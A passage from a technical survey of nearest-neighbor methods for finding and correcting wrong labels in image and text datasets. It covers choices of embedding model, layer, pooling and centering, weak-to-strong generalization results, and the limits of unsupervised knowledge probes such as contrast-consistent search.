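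On the Clothing1M images, CANOLA lowered the error rate to 28.5%. Nguyen and colleagues also relabeled each of three other image datasets three times, using a vision-language model, a classifier trained on a few true labels, and an algorithm that spreads a few true labels to similar images. The neighbor vote lowered the error rate in all ten image tests, including Clothing1M, by 0.2 to 4.8 percentage points. CANOLA lowered it further in nine and tied the vote in one. The gap between the two methods was largest on RESISC45, a set of aerial photographs in 45 classes. The vision-language model had mislabeled 35.9% of these photographs, which the vote reduced to 33.7% and CANOLA to 21.2%.

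One RESISC45 photograph shows a meadow that looks like a forest. The vision-language model labeled it correctly, but the neighbor vote changed the label to "forest". CANOLA also flagged the label at first but kept it.

Fewer wrong labels did not always produce a better classifier. In one test on OrganAMNIST, a set of medical images, CANOLA reduced the share of wrong labels from 27.6% to 21.5%, but the class-averaged F1 of a classifier trained on the resulting labels fell from 0.80 to 0.75. In another OrganAMNIST test, the vote and CANOLA both left 14.8% of labels wrong, but the classifier scored 0.87 after the vote and 0.83 after CANOLA. The classifier's score evidently depends on which labels a method corrects, as well as how many. Nguyen and colleagues found the best values for some of CANOLA's settings, such as the length of the first training stage, by measuring the true error rate.

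Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, study a harder situation, where someone has only a finished model that has already memorized its wrong labels. Their method, the label-swap audit, computes an example's gradient, the direction in which training on it would change the model's weights. It compares the gradient's pattern, ignoring its size, with the average pattern for each class. The audit flags the example if it fits better after its label is swapped for that of the closest other class.

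Li and colleagues include a neighbor vote as a baseline, but they find the neighbors in the embeddings of the model being audited. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 labels that the vote flags after 2 and 40 epochs of training.

| Labels | Truly wrong | Vote after 2 epochs | Vote after 40 epochs | Label-swap after 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, one worker per image | 16.5% | 17.6% | 3.1% | 11.8% |
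| Random flips | 20.3% | 22.3% | 8.8% | 19.4% |
| Crowd, worst label per image | 39.4% | 45.0% | 9.0% | 28.9% |
| Random flips | 58.4% | 84.9% | 25.0% | 54.8% |

The collapse after 40 epochs is the memorization that Zhu and colleagues warned about, since by then the model predicts nearly every wrong label. The 84.9% after two epochs comes instead from the voting rule, which flags a label when most of its ten neighbors have some other label. With 58.4% of labels wrong, a correct label matches only about 42% of its neighbors' labels even when all the neighbors truly belong to the same class, so the rule flags about six in ten correct labels. SimiFeat-V flags a label only when another label gets more votes, so it handles heavy random noise much better.

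Li and colleagues did not run SimiFeat, because it requires a separate encoder and therefore different inputs. A rough comparison is still possible because they report the share of labels flagged, the precision and the true noise rate. Recall is the share flagged times the precision, divided by the noise rate. On one crowd worker's labels, for example, confident learning flagged 14.4% with a precision of 0.943, which gives a recall of 0.82 and an F1 of 0.88.

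| Dataset and noise | SimiFeat-R with CLIP | Confident learning with CLIP (2022) | Confident learning (2026) | Label-swap after memorization (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, crowd (16–17%) | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100, crowd (about 40%) | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric (60%) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric (60%) | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

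Small differences between these scores mean little because they come from different models, the 2026 scores cover samples of 5,000 images, and the two sets of CIFAR-10 crowd labels were collected separately, though their error rates are similar. But confident learning has caught up with SimiFeat on crowd labels. In 2026 it used a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and predicted each image's class with a copy of the model that had not trained on that image. This took four extra training runs, or about 23 minutes on one GPU. Among methods that train on the noisy labels, only the label-swap audit clearly beats the neighbor-based detectors, and only on CIFAR-100 with symmetric noise.

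A much simpler detector, the model's loss on each example after only two epochs of training, also did well. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the given label. It separated wrong from right labels with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on the CIFAR-10 crowd labels and 0.93 on those for CIFAR-100. Training on noisy labels does little harm if the model is already strong and training stops early. Zhu and colleagues' objection that nobody knows when to stop still applies, though two epochs worked in all of these tests.

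Human mistakes are harder to find than random ones. For similar numbers of wrong labels on CIFAR-10, confident learning has an F1 of 0.97 on random flips and 0.88 on crowd labels by the same calculation. The label-swap audit's F1 drops from 0.96 to 0.80. People confuse classes that look alike, so a model can fit their mistakes more easily.

### Text

Results on text are less consistent, partly because the tests differ. In *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025) tested a neighbor method on IMDB film reviews and on Snippets, a set of web search results in eight categories. They finetuned BERT on labels with artificial errors and scored each example by how many of its nearest neighbors share its label. They drew the neighbors from 1,000 separate validation examples whose labels they had not corrupted. This makes the task easier than SimiFeat's, in which the neighbors'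 labels are as doubtful as the label being checked.

With 10% random label errors, 89% of the labels that the method ranked as most suspicious on Snippets were wrong, as were 73% on IMDB. The Snippets figure fell to 64% when Dang and colleagues instead mislabeled examples that lay close together. Embeddings from frozen Llama models did much worse than those from the finetuned BERT in nearly every test.

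Dang and colleagues also deleted the 20% most suspicious Snippets labels and retrained. With random errors, the neighbor method using cosine similarity raised test accuracy from 88.6% to 89.4%, while all seven competing scores, based on the model's confidence or gradients, lowered it. When errors always changed a given class to the same other class, deleting labels by the model's confidence gave 87.4% accuracy, compared with 85.0% for the neighbor method. They did not test other neighbor methods, such as SimiFeat or deep k-NN, or human labeling errors.

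Nguyen and colleagues' text tests include a neighbor-vote baseline. Both the baseline and CANOLA use frozen BERT embeddings. The texts are news articles from AGNews, in four categories, and questions from Yahoo! Answers, in ten categories.

| Texts and labeler | Wrong before | After the vote | After CANOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, language model | 19.0% | 22.1% | 16.3% |
| News, classifier trained on a few true labels | 12.3% | 11.6% | 10.8% |
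| News, labels spread from similar texts | 16.0% | 12.8% | 10.7% |
| News, combined labeling rules | 44.1% | 33.6% | 16.4% |
| Questions, language model | 40.0% | 48.4% | 35.9% |
| Questions, classifier trained on a few true labels | 47.1% | 48.5% | 42.0% |
| Questions, labels spread from similar texts | 55.9% | 52.3% | 42.1% |
| Questions, combined labeling rules | 78.3% | 73.9% | 68.0% |

The vote made the labels worse in three of the eight tests, including both tests with labels from a language model. For the questions that a language model labeled, the vote must have changed at least 8.4% of all labels from right to wrong. Two likely causes are that the language model repeats its mistakes on similar questions and that BERT places questions from different categories close together, but we can't tell from these numbers how much each contributed. CANOLA used the same embeddings and improved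 the labels in all eight tests, so BERT's embeddings contain information about the categories that a vote of nearest neighbors misses.

The neighbor vote did worst on text in Li and colleagues' tests. They finetuned three language models on noisy labels, including a set of human labels for news articles in which 37.8% of the labels were wrong, and then looked for the wrong labels. The vote's AUROC averaged 0.53 over nine tests, barely better than chance. The label-swap audit averaged 0.72, and TracIn, which needs copies of the model saved during training, averaged 0.76.

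Dang and colleagues' neighbors did much better in a finetuned BERT, probably because the neighbors had uncorrupted labels and the researchers limited memorization by keeping the training checkpoint that did best on validation data. None of the three papers tests neighbor voting in frozen embeddings on human labeling errors in text, which would be the closest equivalent of SimiFeat's result on the CIFAR-10 crowd labels.

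## Which embedding model and which layer to use

The embedding determines which examples count as neighbors, and the neighbor vote depends on them. Anyone running a detector has to choose a pretrained model, one of its layers and, for text, a way to combine the word vectors into one.

### What pretraining brings close together

Supervised pretraining teaches a network to sort labeled examples into fixed classes. A network trained on ImageNet's thousand classes places photographs of the same dog breed close together, but its training does little to preserve differences that don't help separate those classes.

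SimCLR, which produced the embeddings for SimiFeat's main image tests, needs no labels. It makes two versions of each photograph with random changes, such as cropping or shifting the color, and trains the network to give both versions similar embeddings and other photographs different ones. The network learns to ignore whatever those changes affect, so if they include color, its embeddings may not separate ripe tomatoes from unripe ones well.

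CLIP learns from images paired with captions, so it mostly captures what people mention in captions. DINOv2 learns from images alone by producing matching outputs for different crops of the same image. Masked autoencoders (MAE) learn to fill in hidden parts of an image, which requires them to capture a lot of detail but does not directly train them to embed images of the same class close together.

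BERT learns to fill in missing words and Llama to predict the next one. Neither task requires two texts with the same meaning to have similar vectors. Sentence-embedding models get further training on pairs of related texts, such as paraphrases, which pulls the two vectors in each pair together. Distances between their vectors are more useful for finding neighbors, but the choice of training pairs determines which texts count as similar. If most pairs are matched by topic, an admiring and a scathing review of the same film may end up close together.

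### How image models compare

Zhu and colleagues ran SimiFeat-R with several embedding models. The table gives the F1 for finding wrong labels and the share of pure neighborhoods, in which an image and its ten nearest neighbors all have the same true class. SimCLR was trained on the images of the dataset it was tested on.

| Embedding model | CIFAR-10: pure | F1, crowd | F1, instance-dependent | CIFAR-100: pure | F1, crowd | F1, instance-dependent |
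|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 36% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 11% | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| ResNet34, ImageNet | 48% | 0.80 | 0.82 | 16% | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 46% | 0.78 | 0.82 | 16% | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| CLIP | 64% | 0.87 | 0.91 | 20% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| ResNet34, SimCLR | 69% | 0.83 | 0.85 | 22% | 0.75 | 0.74 |

(The 0.85 for SimCLR is 0.82 in Zhu and colleagues' main comparison, for what appears to be the same test.)

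Models with purer neighborhoods usually have a higher F1, but not always. On both datasets, SimCLR has the purest neighborhoods but a lower F1 than CLIP. On CIFAR-100, it has twice as many pure neighborhoods as ResNet18 but the same F1 on crowd labels. Larger models aren't reliably better either, since ResNet50 does slightly worse than the smaller ResNet34.

The relationship is probably loose partly because a single neighbor from another class makes a neighborhood impure, even though the vote may still be right. This would also explain how ResNet18 can be useful on CIFAR-100 with only 11% pure neighborhoods. If every neighbor had the same, independent chance of sharing the image's class, 11% purity would imply a chance of about 80%. Zhu and colleagues do not report the number of neighbors from other classes, so their results cannot confirm this explanation.

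Zhu and colleagues also tested networks trained on one CIFAR dataset and used on the other. On crowd labels, those networks did worse than all of these general-purpose models.

Di Salvo and colleagues compared eight models by how accurately WANN classified new images when the training labels were correct. These are the results for the larger version of each model:

| Embedding model | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
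|---|---|---|
| MAE | 83.0% | 56.2% |
| ResNet101, ImageNet | 87.3% | 64.6% |
| CLIP | 95.7% | 75.7% |
| DINOv2 | 99.4% | 91.7% |

MAE has nearly seven times as many parameters as ResNet101 but did worse. Di Salvo and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 beat CLIP because it did not have to learn from ambiguous captions. DINOv2 also trained on less data, 142 million images compared with CLIP's 400 million image-caption pairs.

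These figures measure classification, and Di Salvo and colleagues did not repeat the comparison for finding wrong labels. They did run WANN on noisy labels with a second model, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels. On CIFAR-100, replacing the correct labels with crowd labels, 40% of them wrong, lowered accuracy by 6.2 points with DINOv2 (from 91.7% to 85.4%) and by 6.7 points with the ImageNet model (from 77.6% to 71.0%). The drop was similar for both models, and most of the difference in their final accuracy came from the embeddings.

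The same experiments show that an embedding can contain information that distances between embeddings don't reflect. With correct CIFAR-100 labels, a linear classifier trained on the DINOv2 embeddings reached 93.4% accuracy, close to WANN's 91.7%. On the ImageNet model's embeddings, the linear classifier reached 84.7% and WANN 77.6%. A linear classifier learns which combinations of entries separate the classes, while a distance counts every entry equally. Published scores for embedding models often come from linear classifiers, so a high score does not guarantee that an embedding's nearest neighbors will be useful for judging labels. Removing the least reliable labels and then compressing the ImageNet model's embeddings with LDA raised WANN's accuracy from 77.6% to 81.9%.

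### Models trained on the same kind of data

A model trained on general photographs may not suit specialized data. Zhang and colleagues compared three models related to CLIP by testing LEMON on chest X-rays and their radiology reports, after giving 40% of the X-rays the report of another patient with the same disease label. The table gives the AUROC for finding the swapped reports with two methods. The first uses only the distance between an X-ray and its report, and the second is LEMON with its default settings, which also uses the neighbors.

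| Embedding model | Trained on | Distance alone | With neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Biomedical images and text | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| CLIP, trained from scratch | The X-rays with the swapped reports | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| CheXzero | The X-rays with the correct reports | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Changing the embedding model raised the AUROC by up to 0.24, while adding the neighbors raised it by 0.02 at most. CheXzero's score is an upper bound that nobody could reach in practice, because the model was trained on the correct version of the dataset under review.

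The middle row is more useful. Zhang and colleagues trained this model on about 369,000 X-rays, 40% of them with the wrong report, for ten epochs without early stopping. It still beat a model trained on a large outside collection of biomedical images. This does not necessarily contradict Zhu and colleagues' advice not to train on doubtful labels, because the errors are of a different kind. A swapped report could be any of many thousands, so the errors are not consistent, unlike those of a labeler who repeatedly calls dogs "cats". Zhang and colleagues recommend training from scratch only for large datasets.

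An image-text model can also check a label without using neighbors, by comparing the image directly with the name of its class. In Zhang and colleagues' test on miniImageNet, whose wrong labels came from the web, this check had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a neighbor method adapted from Bahri and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 with human mistakes, the neighbor method was better, at 0.98 compared with 0.92.

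### Why the logit layer absorbs wrong labels

Let z be a classifier's logits, p the probabilities it computes from them, and y a vector with a 1 for the recorded label and 0 everywhere else. Under the usual training loss, cross-entropy, each training step pushes the logits in the direction

y − p

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a dog probabilities of 0.8 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat", and the recorded label is "cat". The push is +0.9 on the "cat" logit and −0.8 on the "dog" logit. After enough training steps on this label, the image's logits look like those of a cat photograph.

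The embedding h in the layer before the logits is less exposed to label errors. The logits are z = Wh, where W is the last layer's weight matrix, so the push on h is Wᵀ(y − p). The entries of y − p sum to zero, so with ten classes this push can only move h in nine independent directions. In a ResNet34, h has 512 dimensions, so most of the embedding receives no direct push toward the wrong class. The errors still affect it indirectly, because training also changes the earlier layers.

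Kong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *KNN-enhanced Deep Learning Against Noisy Labels*, compared three layers of a 32-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric label noise: the first convolutional layer, the last convolutional layer and the fully connected layer after it. In each layer, they tried to recover the true labels by a vote among neighbors, counting only the labels of images that the network had learned easily, since these labels are more likely to be right.

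In the first layer, images of all classes were mixed, since early layers respond to simple features such as edges and colors. Both later layers grouped images by class, but the last convolutional layer recovered more true labels than the other two. Kong and colleagues consider the fully connected layer unsuitable because it is so close to the logits.

A separate test compared the network's own predictions with a neighbor vote in its embeddings. When the neighbors had correct labels, the vote suffered less from overfitting than the predictions did, so the embeddings remained useful after the predictions had started to repeat the wrong labels. When the neighbors' labels were noisy, the vote was slightly worse but still clearly better than the predictions. These tests used one dataset and random label errors, and errors that follow a pattern might damage the deeper layers more.

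Freezing a model keeps wrong labels from changing its embeddings, but they can still distort the logits of a new layer trained on them. In Zhu and colleagues' tests with a frozen CLIP model, neighbor voting in these logits trailed voting in the embeddings by the most on CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise. With this noise, all the mistakes in a class go to the same wrong class, so a linear layer can easily learn them. A detector should therefore use the layer before the logits, even when the rest of the model is frozen.

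### Layers and pooling in language models

A language model such as Llama has no class scores, but its final layers have a similar problem. It is trained to predict the next word, so those layers increasingly represent what is likely to come next. The earliest layers stay close to the individual words. The middle layers are therefore a reasonable place to look for concepts such as "harmful" or "correct", and EleutherAI's choice of layer 16 out of 32 is consistent with this. But the best layer can vary with the model and the concept, so it is worth comparing several.

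Trying more layers takes little extra computing, because one pass through the model produces the vectors of every layer. It mainly takes more storage. Llama 3 8B's vectors have 4,096 numbers each, so at four bytes per number, storing one vector for each of 50,000 texts takes about 0.8 gigabytes per layer, or about 26 gigabytes for all 32 layers.

Pooling turns the vectors of a text's tokens (words and word fragments) within a layer into one vector. In Llama, each token's vector can reflect only that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text. That vector also depends heavily on how the text ends. If two unrelated replies both end in "Let me know if you have any questions.", similar words are likely to follow, so the replies' last vectors may be more alike than their contents.

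Averaging over all tokens reduces this dependence on the ending but can dilute a small, decisive detail. In a 200-token solution to an algebra problem, a dropped minus sign directly changes only one or two of the 200 vectors. Later vectors may also change, because they depend on the earlier text, but the average will mostly reflect the topic and wording. Averaging is therefore better suited to qualities present throughout the text, such as its subject or tone.

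Another option is to end every text with the same question, such as "Is this reply harmful?", and take the vector at the last position. This makes the vector more likely to reflect the concept being labeled. It also makes the neighbor check more like asking the strong model for its own answer, so the check is less useful if that answer is unreliable.

Published tests rarely separate the effects of the embedding model, the layer and the pooling. Dang and colleagues found that frozen Llama embeddings did much worse than those of a finetuned BERT, but the two models differed in architecture, size and training on the task, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the layer or the pooling.

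### Hubs and crowded embeddings

Even a good layer can produce poor neighbors if its vectors are badly distributed. One common problem is crowding, in which all the vectors point in roughly the same direction because they share a large component. Every pair then has a high cosine similarity, whatever the texts are about.

Crowding can also create hubs, examples that appear among the nearest neighbors of a great many others. Suppose every embedding is the sum of a common vector of length 3 and a part of its own at right angles to it. The example under review has an own part of length 1, and two other examples compete to be its neighbor:

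| Candidate | Length of its own part | Similarity of own parts | Cosine of full embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.950 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.953 |

B ranks as the nearer neighbor, although A has more in common with the example. B's own part is so short that its embedding points almost exactly along the common vector, which makes it fairly similar to everything. An example whose own part has a similarity of 0 to B's still has a cosine of 0.947 with B. It has a lower cosine with any full-length example whose own part is less than about 0.47 similar to its own. B will therefore turn up in many neighborhoods where it doesn't belong.

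Hubs matter because their labels count in many votes. Each example has k neighbors, so the average example appears in k neighborhoods. With k = 10, an example that appears in 2,000 neighborhoods has 200 times the average influence, and if its label is wrong, it adds a wrong vote to all 2,000. A user can check for hubs without true labels by counting how often each example appears as a neighbor.

The simplest remedy is centering, which means subtracting the average embedding of the dataset from every embedding. If this removes the common vector in the example above, the cosines become 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, and A is the nearer neighbor again. The next step is usually to normalize, or scale every vector to length 1. Cosine similarity and ordinary (Euclidean) distance then give the same ranking of neighbors, because for vectors of length 1

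‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2·cos(u, v)

If the embeddings aren't normalized, the two measures can give different neighbors. Zhang and colleagues treat the choice between them as a setting to tune on trusted labels.

Centering also makes similarity weights more useful. In a crowded embedding, a close neighbor might have a cosine similarity of 0.98 and an irrelevant one 0.90, so weighting votes by similarity counts them almost equally. In the example above, centering changes these similarities to 0.8 and 0.

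Centering can cause problems when one class dominates the dataset. If 95% of replies are safe, the average embedding lies close to the safe replies, and subtracting it leaves many of them with short vectors whose directions are mostly random. Averaging over a sample balanced by weak label reduces this problem, though it relies on those labels being roughly right. A user can also limit the influence of hubs by counting a vote only if the two examples are on each other's lists of neighbors, but this leaves some examples with few votes.

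If a few entries of an embedding have much larger values than the rest, they can dominate every comparison. Dividing each entry by its standard deviation puts the entries on the same scale, but it amplifies those that contain mostly noise. Principal component analysis (PCA) instead keeps only the directions in which the embeddings vary most. Di Salvo and colleagues reduced their embeddings to 200 such directions, which preserved about 77% of the variance on average. With noisy labels, classification was less accurate with PCA than with LDA on the filtered labels. The directions that vary most may not be the ones that separate the classes, and none of these methods can add information that the layer lacks.

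### Choosing with a small trusted set

Without true labels, a user can't reliably choose an embedding by how often neighbors' weak labels agree, because agreement also rises when the embedding groups examples on which the labeler makes the same mistake. The labeler's own embedding could easily score highest on this measure, even though it would be one of the worst for finding that labeler's errors.

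A few hundred trusted labels are a much better basis for the choice. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on four captioning datasets, 100 to 500 labeled examples were enough to tune LEMON's settings. The same kind of set can be used to compare embeddings:

1. Choose a few candidates, such as two models trained on similar data and two or three layers of each. Center and normalize them all in the same way.
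2. Draw 300 examples at random, and have an expert label them without seeing the weak labels.
3. For each candidate, find the ten nearest neighbors of every trusted example in the full dataset. Count how often the vote of their weak labels matches the expert's label.
4. Compare the best candidates on the trusted examples where their votes differ, because the others cannot show which is better.
5. Test the winner on another 100 or so trusted examples that played no part in the choice.

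Step 3 uses the accuracy of the vote rather than recall because accuracy depends on all 300 examples, while recall depends only on the wrong labels. If the vote is right 90% of the time, the standard error of its accuracy is about 1.7 percentage points. If 60 labels are wrong and the detector finds 80% of them, the standard error of recall is about 5 points, which is too large to separate most of the models in the tables above.

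For step 4, suppose two candidates' votes differ on 25 of the 300 examples, with one right on 18 and the other right on 7. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time. A split of 14 to 11 would be very little evidence that one is better, so the expert can then label more examples from the full dataset on which the two votes differ. Many of these will probably lie near class boundaries, where Nguyen and colleagues expect neighbor-based correction to work less well because similar examples can rightly have different labels.

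Step 5 is necessary because the top score among many candidates is usually partly due to luck. If 24 equally good candidates had independent errors, the top score would on average be about two standard errors too high, or more than 3 points in this example.

The new examples also show whether the vote is more accurate than the weak labels. If the weak labels match the expert's labels 85% of the time and the vote only 80%, replacing every label with the vote would make the dataset worse. Disagreements between the vote and the weak labels could still help the expert decide which labels to check first.

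## What the strong model must already represent

A trusted set can identify the best of several embeddings, but even that one won't help if none of them represents the concept being labeled. Nearby examples share the features that the strong model's representation emphasizes, and the labels may depend on different ones.

### One dataset with two labelings

Imagine 10,000 answers to exam questions, half on chemistry and half on history. In each subject, half of the answers are true. One weak model labels every answer by subject, another labels it "true" or "false", and each mislabels a random 20% of them. The embedding places texts on the same subject close together, so an answer's neighbors always share its subject.

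For the subject labels, a vote of 11 neighbors is right 99% of the time, and a detector that flags every label that disagrees with the vote has an F1 of 0.97. If the embedding doesn't represent truth, so that "water boils at 100 °C at sea level" and "water boils at 90 °C at sea level" are next to each other, an answer's neighbors are as likely to be false as true, whether or not the answer itself is true. The vote on truth is then right half the time, and the detector flags half of the right labels and half of the wrong ones. Its F1 is 0.29, lower than the 0.33 from flagging every label. Replacing each label with the result of the vote would raise the error rate from 20% to 50%.

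Most embeddings probably lie between these extremes. The table shows what happens to the truth labels as the share of neighbors with the same truth value falls. The last column uses the formula that estimates the noise rate from disagreeing pairs.

| Neighbors with the same truth value | Vote of 11 is right | F1 for finding wrong labels | Estimated noise rate (true rate 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 0.97 | 20% |
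| 90% | 96% | 0.90 | 23% |
| 75% | 85% | 0.70 | 29% |
| 60% | 66% | 0.44 | 37% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.29 | 50% |

Neighbors can still be useful when the strong model represents the concept only weakly. If 60% of an answer's neighbors share its truth value, and this rate holds out to the 101st neighbor, a vote of all 101 is right about 89% of the time. If the rate is 50%, adding more neighbors doesn't help.

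### An embedding that is blind to the concept

The last row of the table holds for any noise rate e. If d is the share of neighbor pairs whose true classes differ, the earlier formula for two equally common classes gives an estimated noise rate of

(1 − (1 − 2e)·√(1 − 2d)) / 2

When d = 1/2, the square root is zero and e drops out, so the estimate is 50%. This at least looks suspicious, since few people would use a labeler that is no more accurate than chance.

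With unequal classes, the result is more misleading. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are harmful, every label is correct, and the embedding doesn't represent harm. Two neighbors then have different labels with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, which the formula for pairs converts to a noise rate of 10%. This is just the share of "harmful" labels, though it looks like a plausible noise rate. Voting fails too, because almost every neighborhood has a "safe" majority, so the detector flags all 100 "harmful" labels and hardly any others. A user who deleted the flagged examples would remove every harmful reply. HOC, which uses triples, can't detect the problem either, because the triples would look the same if every reply were safe and the labeler were wrong 10% of the time.

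A user can test whether neighbors carry any information about the weak labels, without any true labels, by shuffling the weak labels at random among the examples and measuring the disagreement rate again. If the rate stays the same, the neighbors carry no such information. If the rate was lower before shuffling, the embeddings may represent the property being labeled, but neighbors also agree when the labeler repeats its mistakes on similar examples.

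Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Shoring Up the Foundations*, found that the embeddings for one of their tasks lacked information needed to label the examples. The task was to decide whether two people named in a newspaper sentence are married. A sentence that names several people appears in the dataset once for each pair, and the right answer can differ between pairs. But the sentence has the same embedding each time, so examples with opposite answers can lie at distance zero. Chen and colleagues added a question to each sentence asking whether the two people in that pair were spouses. Their method's F1 rose from 48.5 to 50.2 with the question at the beginning of the sentence and to 52.2 with the question at the end. This modest gain came without changing the model or the weak labels.

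### Networks trained for one task and used on another

Zhu and colleagues tested this dependence most directly. They trained image networks of the same size on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, with the correct labels or with no labels, and used each network to find wrong labels in both datasets. The table gives the F1 scores of SimiFeat-R.

| Embedding network trained on | CIFAR-10, crowd | CIFAR-10, instance-dependent | CIFAR-100, crowd | CIFAR-100, instance-dependent |
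|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, correct labels | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, no labels | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100, correct labels | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100, no labels | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Flagging every label | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The network trained on correct CIFAR-10 labels finds CIFAR-10's crowd errors almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.984. No user could reach this ceiling, because the network had memorized the CIFAR-10 images with their labels. On CIFAR-100's crowd errors, the same network scores 0.609, barely more than flagging everything. Training on CIFAR-10 did not require it to preserve the distinctions that CIFAR-100 depends on, such as maple versus oak, since CIFAR-10 has no tree classes.

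The network trained on CIFAR-100's correct labels did better in the other direction, scoring 0.60 on CIFAR-10's crowd labels against a baseline of 0.28. A network that has to separate a hundred classes probably keeps more detail, some of which helps with other tasks.

On CIFAR-100, the CIFAR-10 network trained without labels scored 0.68 on crowd errors, compared with 0.61 for the one trained with labels. Zhu and colleagues conclude that pretraining without labels carries over better to other data. The evidence for this is mixed, because the two CIFAR-100 networks did about equally well on CIFAR-10. Both datasets also sort photographs by the kind of object, and going from the subject of an answer to its truth may be a much bigger change than going from one of these datasets to the other.

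### Reasons to expect that strong models represent the concept

Large language models have learned from far more varied data than these small image networks, so it is more plausible that they represent whatever a weak labeler is trying to label. Burns and colleagues call a concept salient if it is easy to draw out of a model. They measure salience by how well the model does a task when given only a prompt with a description and a few examples, and by how well a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, predicts the right answers.

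Burns and colleagues trained a probe with true labels on the pretrained model's activations, and it reached 72% accuracy. Finetuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%. When they instead finetuned the model on weak labels and then trained a new probe with true labels on its activations, the probe reached 78%. Finetuning on weak labels had therefore closed 60% of the gap between the first probe and full finetuning, and made the true concept easier to read from the activations. This supports the view that the concept was already there in some form. It also points to a disadvantage of frozen embeddings, since a detector that never trains the strong model misses this improvement.

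Burns and colleagues also tested frozen representations. They took embeddings from DINO, an image model trained without labels, and trained a linear layer on them with labels from AlexNet, a much weaker image classifier from 2012. PGR was between 40% and 60%, depending on the version of DINO. DINO's training data included no text or class names, so it cannot have learned the answers from the internet, as a language model might.

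Strong students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on chatbot preferences. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may not represent the comparison naturally or saliently. To test this, they first continued the strong model's ordinary next-word training on the same conversations, good and bad, without the human ratings. This raised the PGR by about 10–20%, even when the ceiling model received the same extra training. Someone planning a neighbor search could train the embedding model in the same way, because this step doesn't use the weak labels.

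Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, try to predict from the representations how much a strong model will gain. They treat finetuning as fitting a linear function to fixed representations, and define each model's principal representations as the part that a sample of the data captures reliably. Their theorem concerns the difference between the predictions of a strong model trained on weak labels and those of one trained on true labels. This difference depends on the overlap between what the strong model's principal representations cover and what the weak model's do not. Weak errors carry over to the strong model only if they fall within this overlap, even when the strong model fits every wrong label in its training data.

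The overlap can be measured without labels, and in experiments with eight datasets, 150 small transformers and 52 language models, it correlated strongly with how well the strong models did. This is good evidence that a strong model's representations affect what it gains from weak labels. But because the measure uses no labels, its value for a given dataset and pair of models is the same whatever the labels are about. For the exam answers above, it would be the same whether the labels marked subject or truth. It can therefore help in choosing between pairs of models, but it can't show which concept the strong model represents.

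Other theoretical work assumes the representation from the start. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024) assumes that the direction determining the true label stands out more in the strong model's features than in the weak model's. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) make a weaker assumption, that the strong model is a two-layer network whose pretraining has identified, for each task, a small subspace containing the right direction, but not the direction itself. They prove that training on a weak model's outputs then finds the direction, and that the number of examples needed grows roughly as s^(3/2), where s is the number of dimensions in the subspace. For a subspace of 100 dimensions, that is on the order of 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

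This explains how weak labels could draw out knowledge a model already has, but not how often real models have such knowledge. The proof also requires the weak model to be closely aligned with the right direction, and the experiments use synthetic data. Even if the assumption holds, a neighbor vote may not benefit, because training can turn the model toward one direction inside the subspace, while distances between frozen embeddings depend on all 10,000 dimensions.

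### When a more prominent feature gets in the way

The case for doubt comes mostly from attempts to find out what a language model knows without using any labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), is a well-known method of this kind. It turns each question into a contrast pair, one text that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No", and trains a probe on the model's activations for both. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of being true that the probe gives the two texts, training minimizes

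(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation, and the second is small when the probe is confident. The hope was that few things in a language model besides knowledge would meet both conditions.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that any yes/no feature of the questions can satisfy the formula perfectly. For example, a probe that gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question contains the letter z, and the reverse when it doesn't, has a loss of zero. So something other than the loss must determine which feature the probe learns.

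Their experiments suggest that which feature a method finds depends on how prominent the feature is. They gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Besides CCS, they tested k-means, which divides the examples into two clusters by distance, and a method based on PCA, which splits them along the direction of greatest variation. On the unmodified reviews, all three methods found the sentiment. With the added words, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. PCA and k-means separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, as did many of the CCS probes.

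A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert at judging reviews. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. But a supervised probe, trained with the right answers, worked well in all the experiments, so the activations still contained the sentiment.
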